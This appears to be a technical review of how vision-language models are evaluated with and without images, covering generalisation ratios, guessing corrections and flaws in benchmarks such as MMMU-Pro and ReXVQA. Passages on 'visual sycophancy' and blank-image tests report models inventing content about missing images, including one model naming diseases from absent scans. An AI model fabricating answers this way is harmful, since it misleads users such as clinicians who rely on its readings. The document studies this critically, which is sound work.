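The rate of explicit refusals also varies by benchmark. Averaged over the five models, 43% of the no-image responses to DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, said that the image was missing, but almost none did on MicroVQA. A refusal on DocVQA barely lowers the score, because a model is unlikely to guess the total on an invoice it can't see. On a multiple-choice test, a model that refuses loses a real chance of guessing correctly, so the same refusal rate distorts the ratio more.

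Unusable answers can also be mistaken for evidence that the model uses the image. In the driving study, the program could not interpret one model's answers for 54 of 144 blank frames, but only 1 of 144 real ones. De Curtò and colleagues found a strong dependence on the image when they ran a statistical test on all outputs, but found no dependence when they repeated it on only the actions that the program could read.

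### Worse than its own language model

Without an image, a vision-language model can perform worse than the language model it was built from. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave the same text-only exam questions, from the MMLU and ARC benchmarks, to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open vision-language model, and Vicuna-1.5-7B, the language model it was built from. Vicuna scored 53.87% and LLaVA 39.77%. LLaVA was also more overconfident, with an average gap of 42 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 20 for Vicuna.

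No-image accuracy can understate how many questions can be answered from the text alone. If LLaVA fails a question without the image, the text may still contain enough information for Vicuna to answer it.

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to a mismatch between training with images and answering without them. An experiment on questions from the VQA dataset supports this. LLaVA scored 88.29% with the original photographs and 72.30% when written descriptions replaced them. When an image generator then drew a new picture from each description, accuracy rose to 84.36%. The generator's only input was the description, so it could add plausible details but no information about the original photograph. Much of the drop must therefore have come from the lack of a picture.

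The evidence is weaker on the exam questions. Adding a generated picture raised LLaVA's accuracy only from 39.77% to 40.05%, so the missing image can't be the whole explanation. Training on images may also have reduced Vicuna's knowledge or its ability to choose among lettered options. Black and white canvases, strings of zeros and random vectors mostly made little difference, and some reduced accuracy.

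A small trained module that predicts substitute visual tokens from the text did help. On 2,017 illustrated questions from ScienceQA, a school science benchmark, LLaVA scored 54.54% with the images and 48.64% without them, a ratio of 0.89. With the substitute tokens and still no images, it scored 56.77%, which would make the ratio 1.04. The module was trained on 2,000 exam questions with their answers, so it isn't a neutral filler and may have improved how LLaVA handles multiple choice. Even so, LLaVA could evidently answer more of these questions from the text than its ordinary no-image score suggests.

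LLaVA-1.5 is old and small, and newer models may lose less. An evaluator with access to the underlying language model can check this by running it on the same questions.

### What a report of the ratio must state

"Without the image" is too vague. Evaluators should state whether they sent nothing, a blank canvas, noise or another picture, whether placeholders remained in the prompt, and which other settings differed between the two runs. Asadi and colleagues, for example, reported that they set GPT-5's reasoning effort to "high" with images and "medium" without them, because the higher setting sometimes led to endless loops. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two settings on the datasets they checked.

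The prompt matters just as much, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another. Replacing the image with a grey canvas changed SmolVLM's action on 11% of frames with de Curtò and colleagues' standard prompt, on 53% with a minimal prompt, and on none with a prompt that included worked examples.

Results for each run should include separate counts of refusals, empty outputs and unreadable answers, along with the token limit and the rule for scoring these responses. Readers can then recalculate the ratio under other rules, such as giving each refusal the expected score of a random guess.

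Finally, a report should state how often the model's output changes when it receives the same image and prompt twice. Commercial models can vary even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. When a grey canvas replaced the image, Kimi-K3 chose a different action on 77% of frames, and this dependence on the image was highly significant in a standard test. But it also chose a different action on 79% of frames when it received the same frame again. De Curtò and colleagues caution that the output settings they used, rather than the model itself, may be the cause.

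Such inconsistency makes the two accuracies less precise but does not push the ratio in a particular direction, because random variation tends to cancel out in an average. It does inflate any count of the questions on which removing the image changed the answer. An evaluator who reports such a count should run the with-image condition twice and compare the count with the number of answers that differ between those two runs.

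## What comparisons with and without images have found

Evaluators who run models with and without images have found generalisation ratios from about 0.1 to nearly 1. Some of the highest are the mirage scores that Asadi and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro on six benchmarks. For the two benchmarks that use videos, they withheld all the frames, up to 50 per question.

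| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Academic subjects | 1,730 | Four options |
| Video-MMMU | Academic subjects, taught by video | 900 | Mostly multiple choice |
| Video-MME | General video | 2,700 | Four options |
| VQA-RAD | Radiology | 430 | Yes/no |
| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 1,042 | Up to five options |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Medicine | 2,000 | Five options |

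On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Averaged over the models, the ratio ranged from 0.60 to 0.99 across benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. Guessing accounts for part of the accuracy without images, especially on VQA-RAD, where the questions are yes/no.

### Is the non-visual part larger than the visual part?

Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that the images brought. They describe this as a non-visual component of performance that is consistently larger than the visual one. With B for no-image accuracy and V for with-image accuracy, the claim is:

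B > V − B, which is the same as B / V > 0.5

So the claim is only that every ratio was above one half. Random guessing without the images is usually enough to produce such a ratio on a yes/no benchmark, and also on a four-option benchmark if accuracy with the images is below 50%.

For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues report how many questions each model answered correctly without images. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly, or 47.9%. The table compares these results with the paper's accuracies with images. The last column assumes four answer options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two benchmarks.

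| Benchmark | Model | With image | No image | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
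| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Gemini-3-Pro's results on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA contradict the claim, since both ratios are slightly below 0.5. After the correction for guessing, only five of the nine ratios are above 0.5.

The counts are also hard to reconcile with the headline averages. The nine raw ratios average 0.63. Gemini-3-Pro's three ratios average 0.50, so its ratios on the other three benchmarks would have to average about 0.90 for its overall mean to reach 0.70. The counts may come from different runs than the mirage scores, possibly with a different prompt. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's no-image accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, the two benchmarks where its ratio is lowest.

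### Which version of MMMU-Pro?

Another problem with the MMMU-Pro ratios is that the two accuracies may come from different tests. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes three settings: one with the usual four options, one with ten, and a "vision-only" setting in which the model receives a screenshot or photograph of the whole question, with no separate text. The official score is the average of the ten-option and vision-only results. Both of these settings are considerably harder than the four-option one. GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options, 54.0% with ten and 49.7% in the vision-only setting.

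Asadi and colleagues describe their version as having four options, but their with-image accuracies for the three models (76.0%, 68.0% and 81.0%) are identical to those in Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 3 Pro. That table doesn't state the setting, but Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a note on the related Gemini 3 Deep Think, gives MMMU-Pro scores as the average of the ten-option and vision-only settings. If the table does the same, and Asadi and colleagues took their figures from it, the ratios are too high because they divide a score on an easier test by a score on a harder one.

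Another result from Asadi and colleagues supports this suspicion. They removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of the 1,730. Gemini-2.5-Pro then scored 68.2% with the images, compared with 68.0% on the full set. The removed questions included all 858 that it had answered correctly without the image, which should have been easier for it than the rest. On MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, the same procedure lowered its accuracy by 27 and 41 points. The most likely explanation is that its four-option accuracy on the full set of MMMU-Pro questions was well above 68.0%.

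Independent results suggest how much this matters. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard that uses the four-option questions, gives with-image accuracies of 83.2% for GPT-5.1, 87.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81.3% for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With these as the denominators, the raw ratios are:

- 0.58 for GPT-5.1 (0.39 after correction)
- 0.61 for Gemini-2.5-Pro (0.44 after correction)
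- 0.51 for Gemini-3-Pro (0.31 after correction)

These figures are estimates, because they combine runs by different evaluators with different prompts and settings, but they are probably closer to the true four-option ratios than those in the table above. They also change the conclusion somewhat, since no corrected ratio is above 0.5.

Even so, the three newer models scored 45–50% on MMMU-Pro without images, compared with 24.9% for random choice among four options. Yue and colleagues had filtered out questions that most of their text-only models could answer.

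### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also tested how well a model that had never been able to process images could do on a medical benchmark. They used ReXVQA, which has about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The questions cover five skills, including deciding whether a finding is present, locating it and choosing between diagnoses. Most of the questions are public, but the benchmark also has a private test set.

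The researchers started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters. It came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the benchmark. They then trained it on 100,000 of the public training questions and their answers, without the X-rays, and called the result a "super-guesser".

On the private test set, the super-guesser outscored all the frontier vision-language models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Although it was given no X-rays, it wrote explanations comparable to the benchmark's reference explanations, and Asadi and colleagues could not tell some of them apart.

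This is strong evidence of a flaw in the benchmark. The wording of the questions and options must contain enough regularities for a small model to answer correctly more often than radiologists do. Asadi and colleagues suggest that such regularities can come from a benchmark's structure or from the way language models write questions. A high score on ReXVQA therefore does not by itself show that a model can read chest X-rays.

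The super-guesser's result is much weaker evidence about the other models. The super-guesser was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and a general-purpose model without that training would have had little chance to learn the same patterns. The frontier models may have got much of their accuracy from the X-rays. An evaluator could find out by running them without the X-rays, which would give each a generalisation ratio. The super-guesser has no such ratio because it can't take images.

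The result doesn't show that the radiologists read the X-rays badly, because they had not practised on the questions. Neither had the people who scored lower than question-only networks on VQA and DAQUAR a decade earlier. A fairer test of how much the X-rays help would compare the super-guesser with a vision-language model trained on the same 100,000 questions with the X-rays included.

### Other benchmarks, from diagrams to photographs

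Yuan and colleagues tested a much wider range of questions without images, 23,250 from 18 benchmarks. Their five models answered each question eight times. No-image accuracy was highest on AI2D, the benchmark about schematic diagrams, at 66.7%. It was 51.2% on MMMU, the original version of MMMU-Pro. With-image accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the models' ratios must average at least 0.67 on AI2D and 0.51 on MMMU. On 40.7% of the questions, the models were right more than half the time without the image (or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions).

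But on other questions, models get very little from the text. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 960 questions from ten sets that mostly test perception and reduced the options to two per question, one right and one wrong. The table shows their results for 20 models, averages from Han and colleagues' laboratory questions, and the results of six open models on Singla and colleagues' free-form questions.

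| Audit | Answer format | With images | Without images | Raw ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Two options | 57–94% | 49–60% | 0.52 to 0.64 for the most accurate model |
| Han and colleagues, mean of 28 models | Mixed | 35.5% | 21.0% | 0.59 |
| Singla and colleagues, source questions | Free-form | 40–69% | 5–9% | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Singla and colleagues, questions written from the image | Free-form | 10–42% | 2–4% | 0.09 to 0.30 |

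For Kang and colleagues' results, the ratio can only be given as a range, because the no-image accuracies are available only as a single range for all 20 models, 49% to 60%. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 93.5% with the images, so its ratio is between 0.52 and 0.64. Chance accuracy is 50%, so its ratio corrected for chance is at most about 0.23, and the uncorrected ratios mostly reflect guessing.

Six of the 20 models are dual encoders, which convert the image and each candidate answer into vectors separately and choose the answer whose vector is closest to the image's. They scored only 57–64% with the images, so their ratios would be high (about 0.78 to 0.88) even if they only guessed when the images were removed.

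Han and colleagues' result is more surprising because experts had removed or revised any questions that people could answer from the text, and many of the questions have no options to choose from. The models still averaged about 21% without the images, or about 23% excluding runs in which they only reported a missing image. Han and colleagues caution that some of the paired runs used different versions of the input, so the drop of 14.5 points may not be entirely due to the missing images.

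The free-form questions written for Singla and colleagues' study have by far the lowest ratios. The researchers took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and asked the models the original question about each image, then new ones. For the hardest set, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from the image alone. The researchers designed this set to give models less help from the text, and no-image accuracy did fall for all six models.

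For five of the six, however, the ratio rose. Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, scored 5.2% without the image and 49.8% with it on the original questions, a ratio of 0.10. On the questions written from the image, it scored 3.0% and 10.0%, a ratio of 0.30. The new questions were harder to answer without the image, but accuracy with the image fell by a larger proportion, which raised the ratio. The no-image accuracies suggest that the new questions depended more on the image, but someone who compared only the ratios would conclude the opposite.

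Singla and colleagues ran the no-image test only on six open models with about 4 to 11 billion parameters, partly because of the cost of running commercial ones. A larger model may answer more of the questions correctly from text alone.

### How much the answer format explains

The number of answer options strongly affects accuracy both with and without images. When Kang and colleagues repeated their test on 192 questions with the original options restored, the models' with-image accuracy fell by 18 to 26 points, and chance accuracy fell from 50% to about 25%. Suppose a model scored 85% with images when given two options and 65% when given the original ones, and guessed at random without images. Its expected ratio would fall from 0.59 to 0.38, although it used the images in the same way.

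Subtracting chance removes the part of the difference caused by random guessing, but the corrected ratios still vary widely. They are at most 0.23 for the best model on Kang and colleagues' perception questions, between 0.31 and 0.44 on MMMU-Pro with the leaderboard's denominators, and up to 0.64 on MedXpertQA-MM. Random guessing explains why the raw ratios on the perception questions look high, but it can't explain why the models do so much better from the text alone on the academic and medical questions.

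Answer options also let a model rule out wrong answers, which may be why the free-form ratios are so low. AI2D, where Yuan and colleagues found the highest no-image accuracy, is one of the 21 sources that Singla and colleagues used, and the models they tested scored below 10% overall on the original questions without the images. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, and many of the questions from the other sources are about charts, scanned documents and street scenes, where the text reveals little about the answer in any format.

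### How much the subject explains

A well-read person could answer questions on some subjects without seeing the image. Yue and colleagues describe an MMMU question that asks for the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, as labelled in a figure. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, wrote that it couldn't see the figure, then chose the right option using the standard order of the stages. It could probably have answered without the options too. By contrast, a model can't learn from text whether the cup in a particular photograph is to the left of the plate.

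The clearest evidence that subject affects the ratio comes from running one model on several benchmarks. In the audit by Ye and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a corrected ratio of 0.62 on MMMU, which uses college exam questions, and 0.00 on MMVP, which tests perception. The model and method were the same, so the difference must come from the questions. Their subject is probably the main reason, although the interval for MMVP is wide and its answer options may also be harder to eliminate.

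Asadi and colleagues found the highest ratios on medical benchmarks. They suggest that expert questions about images are hard to write, and that medicine depends heavily on statistics, which favours models trained on text about whole populations. Their counts give mixed support for a difference between subjects. The three models' average raw ratio is 0.64 on MMMU-Pro and 0.63 on both MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. With the leaderboard's with-image accuracies for MMMU-Pro, its average falls to 0.57, and the corrected averages are 0.38 for MMMU-Pro, 0.49 for MedXpertQA-MM and 0.46 for MicroVQA. The medical and microscopy questions therefore seem somewhat easier to answer from the text, but the gap is modest and based on three models.

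The type of question may matter more than its field. Only 392 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions are about perception. In the other 650, the model has to propose a hypothesis or an experiment, and general knowledge of biology helps. Similarly, 448 of the MedXpertQA-MM questions are about treatment, and a model that can infer the illness from the description of the patient may not need the scan.

A model's default assumptions can also happen to match a benchmark's answers. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. It often gave no diagnosis or reported a normal result, but overall it more often named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. This tendency to report disease would be dangerous in a clinic, but it would raise no-image accuracy on a benchmark made mostly from pictures of diseased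 patients.

### How much the training data explains

Training can help a model answer questions without images in three ways. It can teach general knowledge, such as the order of the stages of infection, which an expert can reasonably be expected to know. It can expose the model to the benchmark's own questions. It can also give the model practice on similar questions from the same source, and the super-guesser is the extreme case of this.

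Leaked questions are harder to identify. The benchmarks are public, and Asadi and colleagues suspect that models have seen many of their questions.

Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the publication of questions does not by itself explain high no-image accuracy. Their questions also came from public benchmarks, some several years old, and their models included recent ones from Google and OpenAI, but no model scored above 60% without the images, where guessing would give 50%. Memorisation may still account for part of the accuracy on MMMU-Pro or MedXpertQA-MM. An evaluator could estimate how much by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty and comparing the models' no-image accuracy on the old and new sets.

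## Why a high ratio does not show that the image was ignored

A high generalisation ratio means that a model can answer many of a benchmark's questions from the text, but not that it does so when it has the image. A model that normally relies on the image may use its general knowledge instead only in the no-image run.

### When the text and the image each suffice

Suppose the image is a photograph of a stop sign and the question is "What does this red octagonal sign tell drivers to do?" A model can answer from the question alone if it knows road signs, or from the image if it can read the word on the sign. On a benchmark of such questions, a model could read every sign correctly and still have a ratio of 1.

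The same ambiguity arises when the model can answer only some of the questions both ways. Suppose it can answer 40% of the questions from the text alone and 50% from the images. If the two abilities are independent, both work on 20% of the questions and at least one works on 70%. Ignoring guesses, the model scores 70% with the images and 40% without them, a ratio of 0.57. If it uses the image only when the text isn't enough, it answers 40% of the questions from the text alone and 30% from the images. If it tries the image first, it answers 50% from the images and another 20% from the text alone. Both strategies give the same two accuracies, and therefore the same ratio.

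Researchers have met this problem with text-only models. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Models trained on the hypotheses alone do surprisingly well, because the people who wrote the examples left clues to the answer in the wording. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one model on the hypotheses alone, which scored 70%, and another on both sentences, which scored 91%.

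To check whether the second model used the premise, they then took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-count model had got right, and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. In one, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, so the hypothesis that she was riding it in a desert went from false to true. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer and usually been wrong. The model trained on both sentences used the premise most of the time, even though it could often have answered without it. It got about 73% of the 300 rewritten examples right, but only 42% of those in which the new premise supported a hypothesis that the old one had left open.

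The result does not hold for every dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested models on ten datasets, including VQA v2, by replacing part of the input with the same part of another example. On reading-comprehension datasets, models that received only the question did very well, yet models trained on the full input changed more than 95% of their answers when given a different passage. On one inference dataset, where the clues in the text were weaker, models changed only 47–82% of their answers. A high score on partial input therefore poorly predicted what a model did with the full input.

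A model can also answer correctly under two different prompts while drawing on the image for one and the text for the other. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes experiments that cut off a model's direct access to the image partway through a response but kept what the model had already computed. The models depended less on that access when the prompt also gave the necessary visual details in words.

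Training does not settle which source a model will prefer. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores images. They show that the difference in average training loss is:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

A, Q and V stand for the answer, the question and the image, and H measures uncertainty. The difference is the uncertainty about the answer that the image removes once the question is known. When the text nearly settles the answer, this difference is close to zero, so training barely rewards using the image. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that models then tend to rely on the text, because the language model is already well trained before it receives any images. That is a good reason to suspect that a model ignores the image, but a model that uses every image fits the same training data at least as well as one that relies on the text.

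### What the two accuracies leave open

Every question in a paired test belongs in one of four cells. With V and B again for the accuracies with and without the image, and J for the share of questions that the model gets right both ways, the cells are:

| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with the image** | J | V − J | V |
| **Wrong with the image** | B − J | 1 − V − B + J | 1 − V |
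| **Total** | B | 1 − B | 1 |

The two accuracies, V and B, don't determine J, the share of questions answered correctly both with and without the image. The share of questions whose correctness changes when the image is removed is (V − J) + (B − J), or V + B − 2J. J can't exceed the smaller of V and B, and it can't fall below the larger of zero and V + B − 1. The share that changes therefore lies between |V − B| and the smaller of V + B and 2 − V − B.

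For a model that scores 80% with the images and 60% without them, the range is 20% to 60%. The table shows the two extremes for 100 questions.

| | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 60 | 40 |
| Right only with the image | 20 | 40 |
| Right only without the image | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong both ways | 20 | 0 |
| **Correctness changes** | **20** | **60** |

The ratio is 0.75 in both columns. In the second, however, the image turns 40 wrong answers into right ones and 20 right answers into wrong ones, so it changes the model's answers on most of the benchmark.

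Published results can leave an even wider range. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% on MedXpertQA-MM with the images and 43.9% without them, so removing the images could have changed whether its answer was correct on anywhere from 22% to 91% of the questions. Asadi and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1 scored 41.1% with the images on the 514 questions that none of their three models answered correctly without them. It was therefore wrong both with and without the images on about 303 of those questions, which lowers the maximum to 60% of the benchmark's 2,000 questions.

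Evaluators can avoid the problem by publishing the four cells, which takes no extra runs. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026), an audit of medical models, does something similar with replacement images. Its visual-benefit rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly only with the original image, and its visual-harm rate is the share that it answers correctly only with the replacement. The accuracy difference is the first rate minus the second. One of Kang and colleagues' statistical checks also groups each model's with-image results by its result on the same question without the image.

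The full table still misses some effects of the image. If the correct answer is "D" and a model answers "B" with the image and "C" without it, the table counts both answers as wrong and doesn't show that the answer changed. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* therefore also reports how often the chosen option changes. But counting changed answers still misses cases where a model reads the stop sign when it has the photograph, recalls the rule when it doesn't, and gives the same answer both times.

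### Eyesight and knowledge in one number

Suppose two models both score 40% without the images, but with them one scores 45% and the other 80%. Their ratios are 0.89 and 0.50, and they differ only because the second model gains more from the images. The first model could have its high ratio because it ignores most of the images, or because it examines every one and misreads most of them.

Knowledge can change the ratio too. Let e be the share of images from which a model can read the answer, and assume again that this is independent of what the model knows. Then:

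V = B + (1 − B)e

If e is 50% and the model can answer 20% of the questions from the text, it scores 60% with the images and has a ratio of 0.33. If further training on text raises the 20% to 40%, its accuracy with the images rises to 70% and the ratio to 0.57. The model still reads images as well as before and may use them just as often.

Rearranging the formula gives e = (V − B) / (1 − B), the share of questions the model would get wrong without the images that it gets right with them. For the two models that score 40% without the images, e is 8% and 67%. This separates visual ability from knowledge better than the ratio does, but only if questions that are hard to answer from the text are no harder than others to answer from the image, which may often not be the case in practice.

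### Do larger models depend less on the image?

*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* reports that Visual Dependence (1 minus the ratio) falls as models grow. Averaged over nine benchmarks, it was 73–74% for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters and 68–70% for those with 30 billion. Fu and colleagues describe the measure as the fraction of correct answers that "required the image". They suggest that larger models answer more questions from world knowledge.

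If that explanation is right, the decline is not evidence that larger models use the image less. Their Visual Dependence would be lower even if they used every image as smaller models do, as in the example where only knowledge improved. The result would still matter to benchmark designers, because it would mean that larger models can more easily answer the questions from the text.

The decline is also small and based on only eight models. The two 30-billion-parameter models use only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so ranking the models by the parameters they use per token would change the order. The average also gives full weight to benchmarks on which the models scored below 10%, where the ratio is unreliable.

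In each family, the smallest model has the lowest Visual Dependence on MMMU, the only benchmark for which the article lists every model. The no-image accuracies below are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | With image | No image | Visual Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 34.4% | 32.5% | 5.5% |
| InternVL3-14B | 57.4% | 49.0% | 14.7% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 27.3% | 35.2% | −28.9% |
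| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.6% | 49.7% | −2.3% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 45.3% | 47.6% | −5.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.8% | 36.5% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.2% | 44.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.0% | 46.5% | 19.9% |

This doesn't show that larger models use the image more, either. The 1-billion-parameter models score close to chance, and guessing pushes their ratios towards 1. Among the Qwen models, Visual Dependence hardly changes with size, but the share of questions a model would get wrong without the images but gets right with them rises from 13% for the smallest to 22% for the largest. The larger models are better both at answering from the text and at using the images, and the two improvements nearly cancel out in the ratio.

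Better evidence for the claim would come from images that contradict what a model expects. If larger models can read such images as well as smaller models can, but give the expected answer more often, they rely less on the image. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) comes close to this design. It uses software diagrams, in which arrows show how the parts relate, and reverses relations that the models expect. It also tests separately whether each model can read the labels and whether it can read the arrows when the labels don't hint at the answer.

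On one task, larger Qwen3 models did better, but larger InternVL3.5 models did worse. On a second task, most of the larger open models did worse than the 2-billion-parameter versions. These results give some support to the idea that increasing a model's size can make it rely more on expectations and less on the image, but they don't establish a general rule.

Other measures don't show a consistent effect of model size either. *To See or To Please* classes a case as a language shortcut if blacking out the image barely changes the output probabilities. The share of such cases fell from 27.5% to 4.7% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but rose from 21.2% to 34.7% between the 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2-Vision.

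In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) divide the information behind a model's answers into four parts: what both the image and the text provide, what only the image provides, what only the text provides, and what emerges only from combining them. They compared small, medium and very large models in five families on two benchmarks where the combination matters most. The text-only share fell in six of the ten steps up in size, and the combined share rose in nine. This is evidence against larger models generally relying more on text, at least on those benchmarks. However, when they retrained an older model, LLaVA-1.5, at two sizes, text-only information grew more in the larger one.

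The method Xiu and colleagues used can't identify cases like the stop sign. It counts information as shared only if the image provides it without the question, and a photograph alone gives little information about the answer to an unknown question. The method would therefore count the stop sign case as text-only, whether or not the model read the sign. So the small amounts of shared information they found don't mean that such cases are rare.

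### Similar accuracy, different answers to a black image

*To See or To Please* also shows how little accuracy reveals about a model's behaviour without an image. The paper tested nine open models on 1,000 questions each, about spatial relations, counting, general reasoning and whether an object is present. With the images, all nine scored between 66.9% and 75.8%. Their responses to a black image were far more varied, as two of them show:

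| | Molmo2-4B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the image | 71.3% | 68.1% |
| Shortcut rate, black image | 99.4% | 14.2% |
| Shortcut rate, random noise | 79.1% | 17.6% |
| Shortcut rate, unrelated photograph | 37.1% | 37.8% |

For the black image, the shortcut rate is the share of responses in which the model invents content instead of refusing, as judged by another language model. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. The paper infers from LLaVA-NeXT's low rate that the model uses the image, but the rate shows only that the model usually declines to answer about a black image. It could still answer questions about real photographs from memory. Conversely, Molmo2 could make something up whenever it receives a black image and still use the image when given a real photograph.

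The last row supports this caution. For an unrelated photograph, the rate counts responses that say the photograph contains objects that are mentioned in the question but missing from the photograph. The two models have almost identical rates, so most of the difference between them seems to lie in how they treat blank input.

That difference would still affect their ratios. If every refusal counted as wrong, LLaVA-NeXT could score at most 14.2% with the black images, so its ratio could not exceed 0.21, while Molmo2's could be much higher.

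The comparison of output probabilities doesn't clearly rank the two models. Language shortcuts made up 25.2% of Molmo2's cases and 29.7% of LLaVA-NeXT's, which reverses the order. But the procedure first excludes cases in which blacking out the image barely raises the probability of statements such as "The image is completely black." This excluded 42.8% of Molmo2's cases and none of LLaVA-NeXT's. Among the remaining cases, language shortcuts made up 44% for Molmo2 and still 29.7% for LLaVA-NeXT. Refusals also shift the output probabilities, so a model that declines to answer about black images will appear to depend more on real ones.

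The cut-off for a language shortcut matters too. Over the range that the paper tried, the overall share varied from 7.0% to 47.7%.

Readers may also come across older figures from this paper's first four versions, which classified 75.9% of all cases as "visual sycophancy", in which a model detects that the image is blank but makes up an answer anyway. The test behind that figure had counted many explicit refusals as invented answers, and the corrected share is 28.1%. After the correction, more accurate models tended to make up answers less often, not more often as first reported. The shortcut rates in the table did not change.

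### What a high ratio does establish

The best defence of the ratio is that it limits how much of a score can count as evidence of vision. If a model scores 70% with the images and 40% without them, its developer can't present the full 70% as proof that the model sees. The scores alone support that claim for only the 30-point difference, or 43% of the full score (1 minus the ratio). The model may have used the images for many more of its answers, but the developer would need other evidence to show that.

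This is a serious limitation for anyone relying on the score. A hospital considering a model for reading scans needs positive evidence that the model uses them, and a high ratio means the benchmark has provided little. Srikanth and Rudinger took a similar view of partial-input tests in their own field, calling them "agnostic warning signs".

Asadi and colleagues mostly make this more limited argument. They write, "We do not claim that models never use images", and conclude that current evaluations often can't distinguish visual understanding from inference from text. They also argue that a model that relies on visual evidence should ask for a missing image instead of answering.

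In one passage, they go further and suggest comparing the distribution of a model's responses with and without images. They say that systems whose outputs don't meaningfully shift are "by definition" not basing their reasoning on the image. But a model can use the image even when the distribution stays the same. Suppose 30% of a set of brain scans show a tumour. A model reports a tumour in exactly those scans when it is given the images, and in a random 30% of cases when it isn't. The distribution of its answers is the same in both conditions, although it reads every scan it is given correctly, so the answers have to be compared scan by scan.

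Some evidence suggests that the accuracy models lose without images is a rough guide to how they use them. Across 26 models, Xiu and colleagues found that this loss correlated with the share of information that came from combining image and text. The correlations were 0.81 and 0.74 on the two benchmarks where the combination matters most, and 0.46 and 0.40 on two others. Some of this correlation is built in, because their measure of that share also compares each model's answers with and without usable visual input.

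### Sampling each question repeatedly

The two-by-two table does not distinguish a lucky guess from a reliable answer. If a model guesses at random on a yes/no test, both with and without the images, its correctness will differ between the two runs on half the questions on average, even though the images have no effect.

Ye and colleagues reduce this problem by asking each question many times. Before training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they collected 16 responses to every question with the image and 16 without it. They used a setting that lets the answers vary. They then subtracted the share of responses that were correct without the image from the share that were correct with it. If the model is right in 14 of 16 responses with the image and 4 of 16 without it, the difference is 0.63. For the model that guesses on yes/no questions, the differences average zero.

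The average over all questions equals the image gain, but the results for individual questions show how that gain is distributed. A gain of 20 points could mean that the image is decisive on a fifth of the questions and irrelevant to the rest, or that it makes a correct answer slightly more likely on all of them. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight responses per question without the image, so they can show how reliably the text leads to the right answer, but not how much the image adds.

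Ye and colleagues used the method to check a set of training questions about points on a graph, which they had designed so that the text alone would not reveal the answers. Without the images, only 133 of 46,080 responses were correct. On 92.9% of the questions, the model did better with the image than without it but still gave a mix of right and wrong answers, so the image provided useful information and the model had room to improve.

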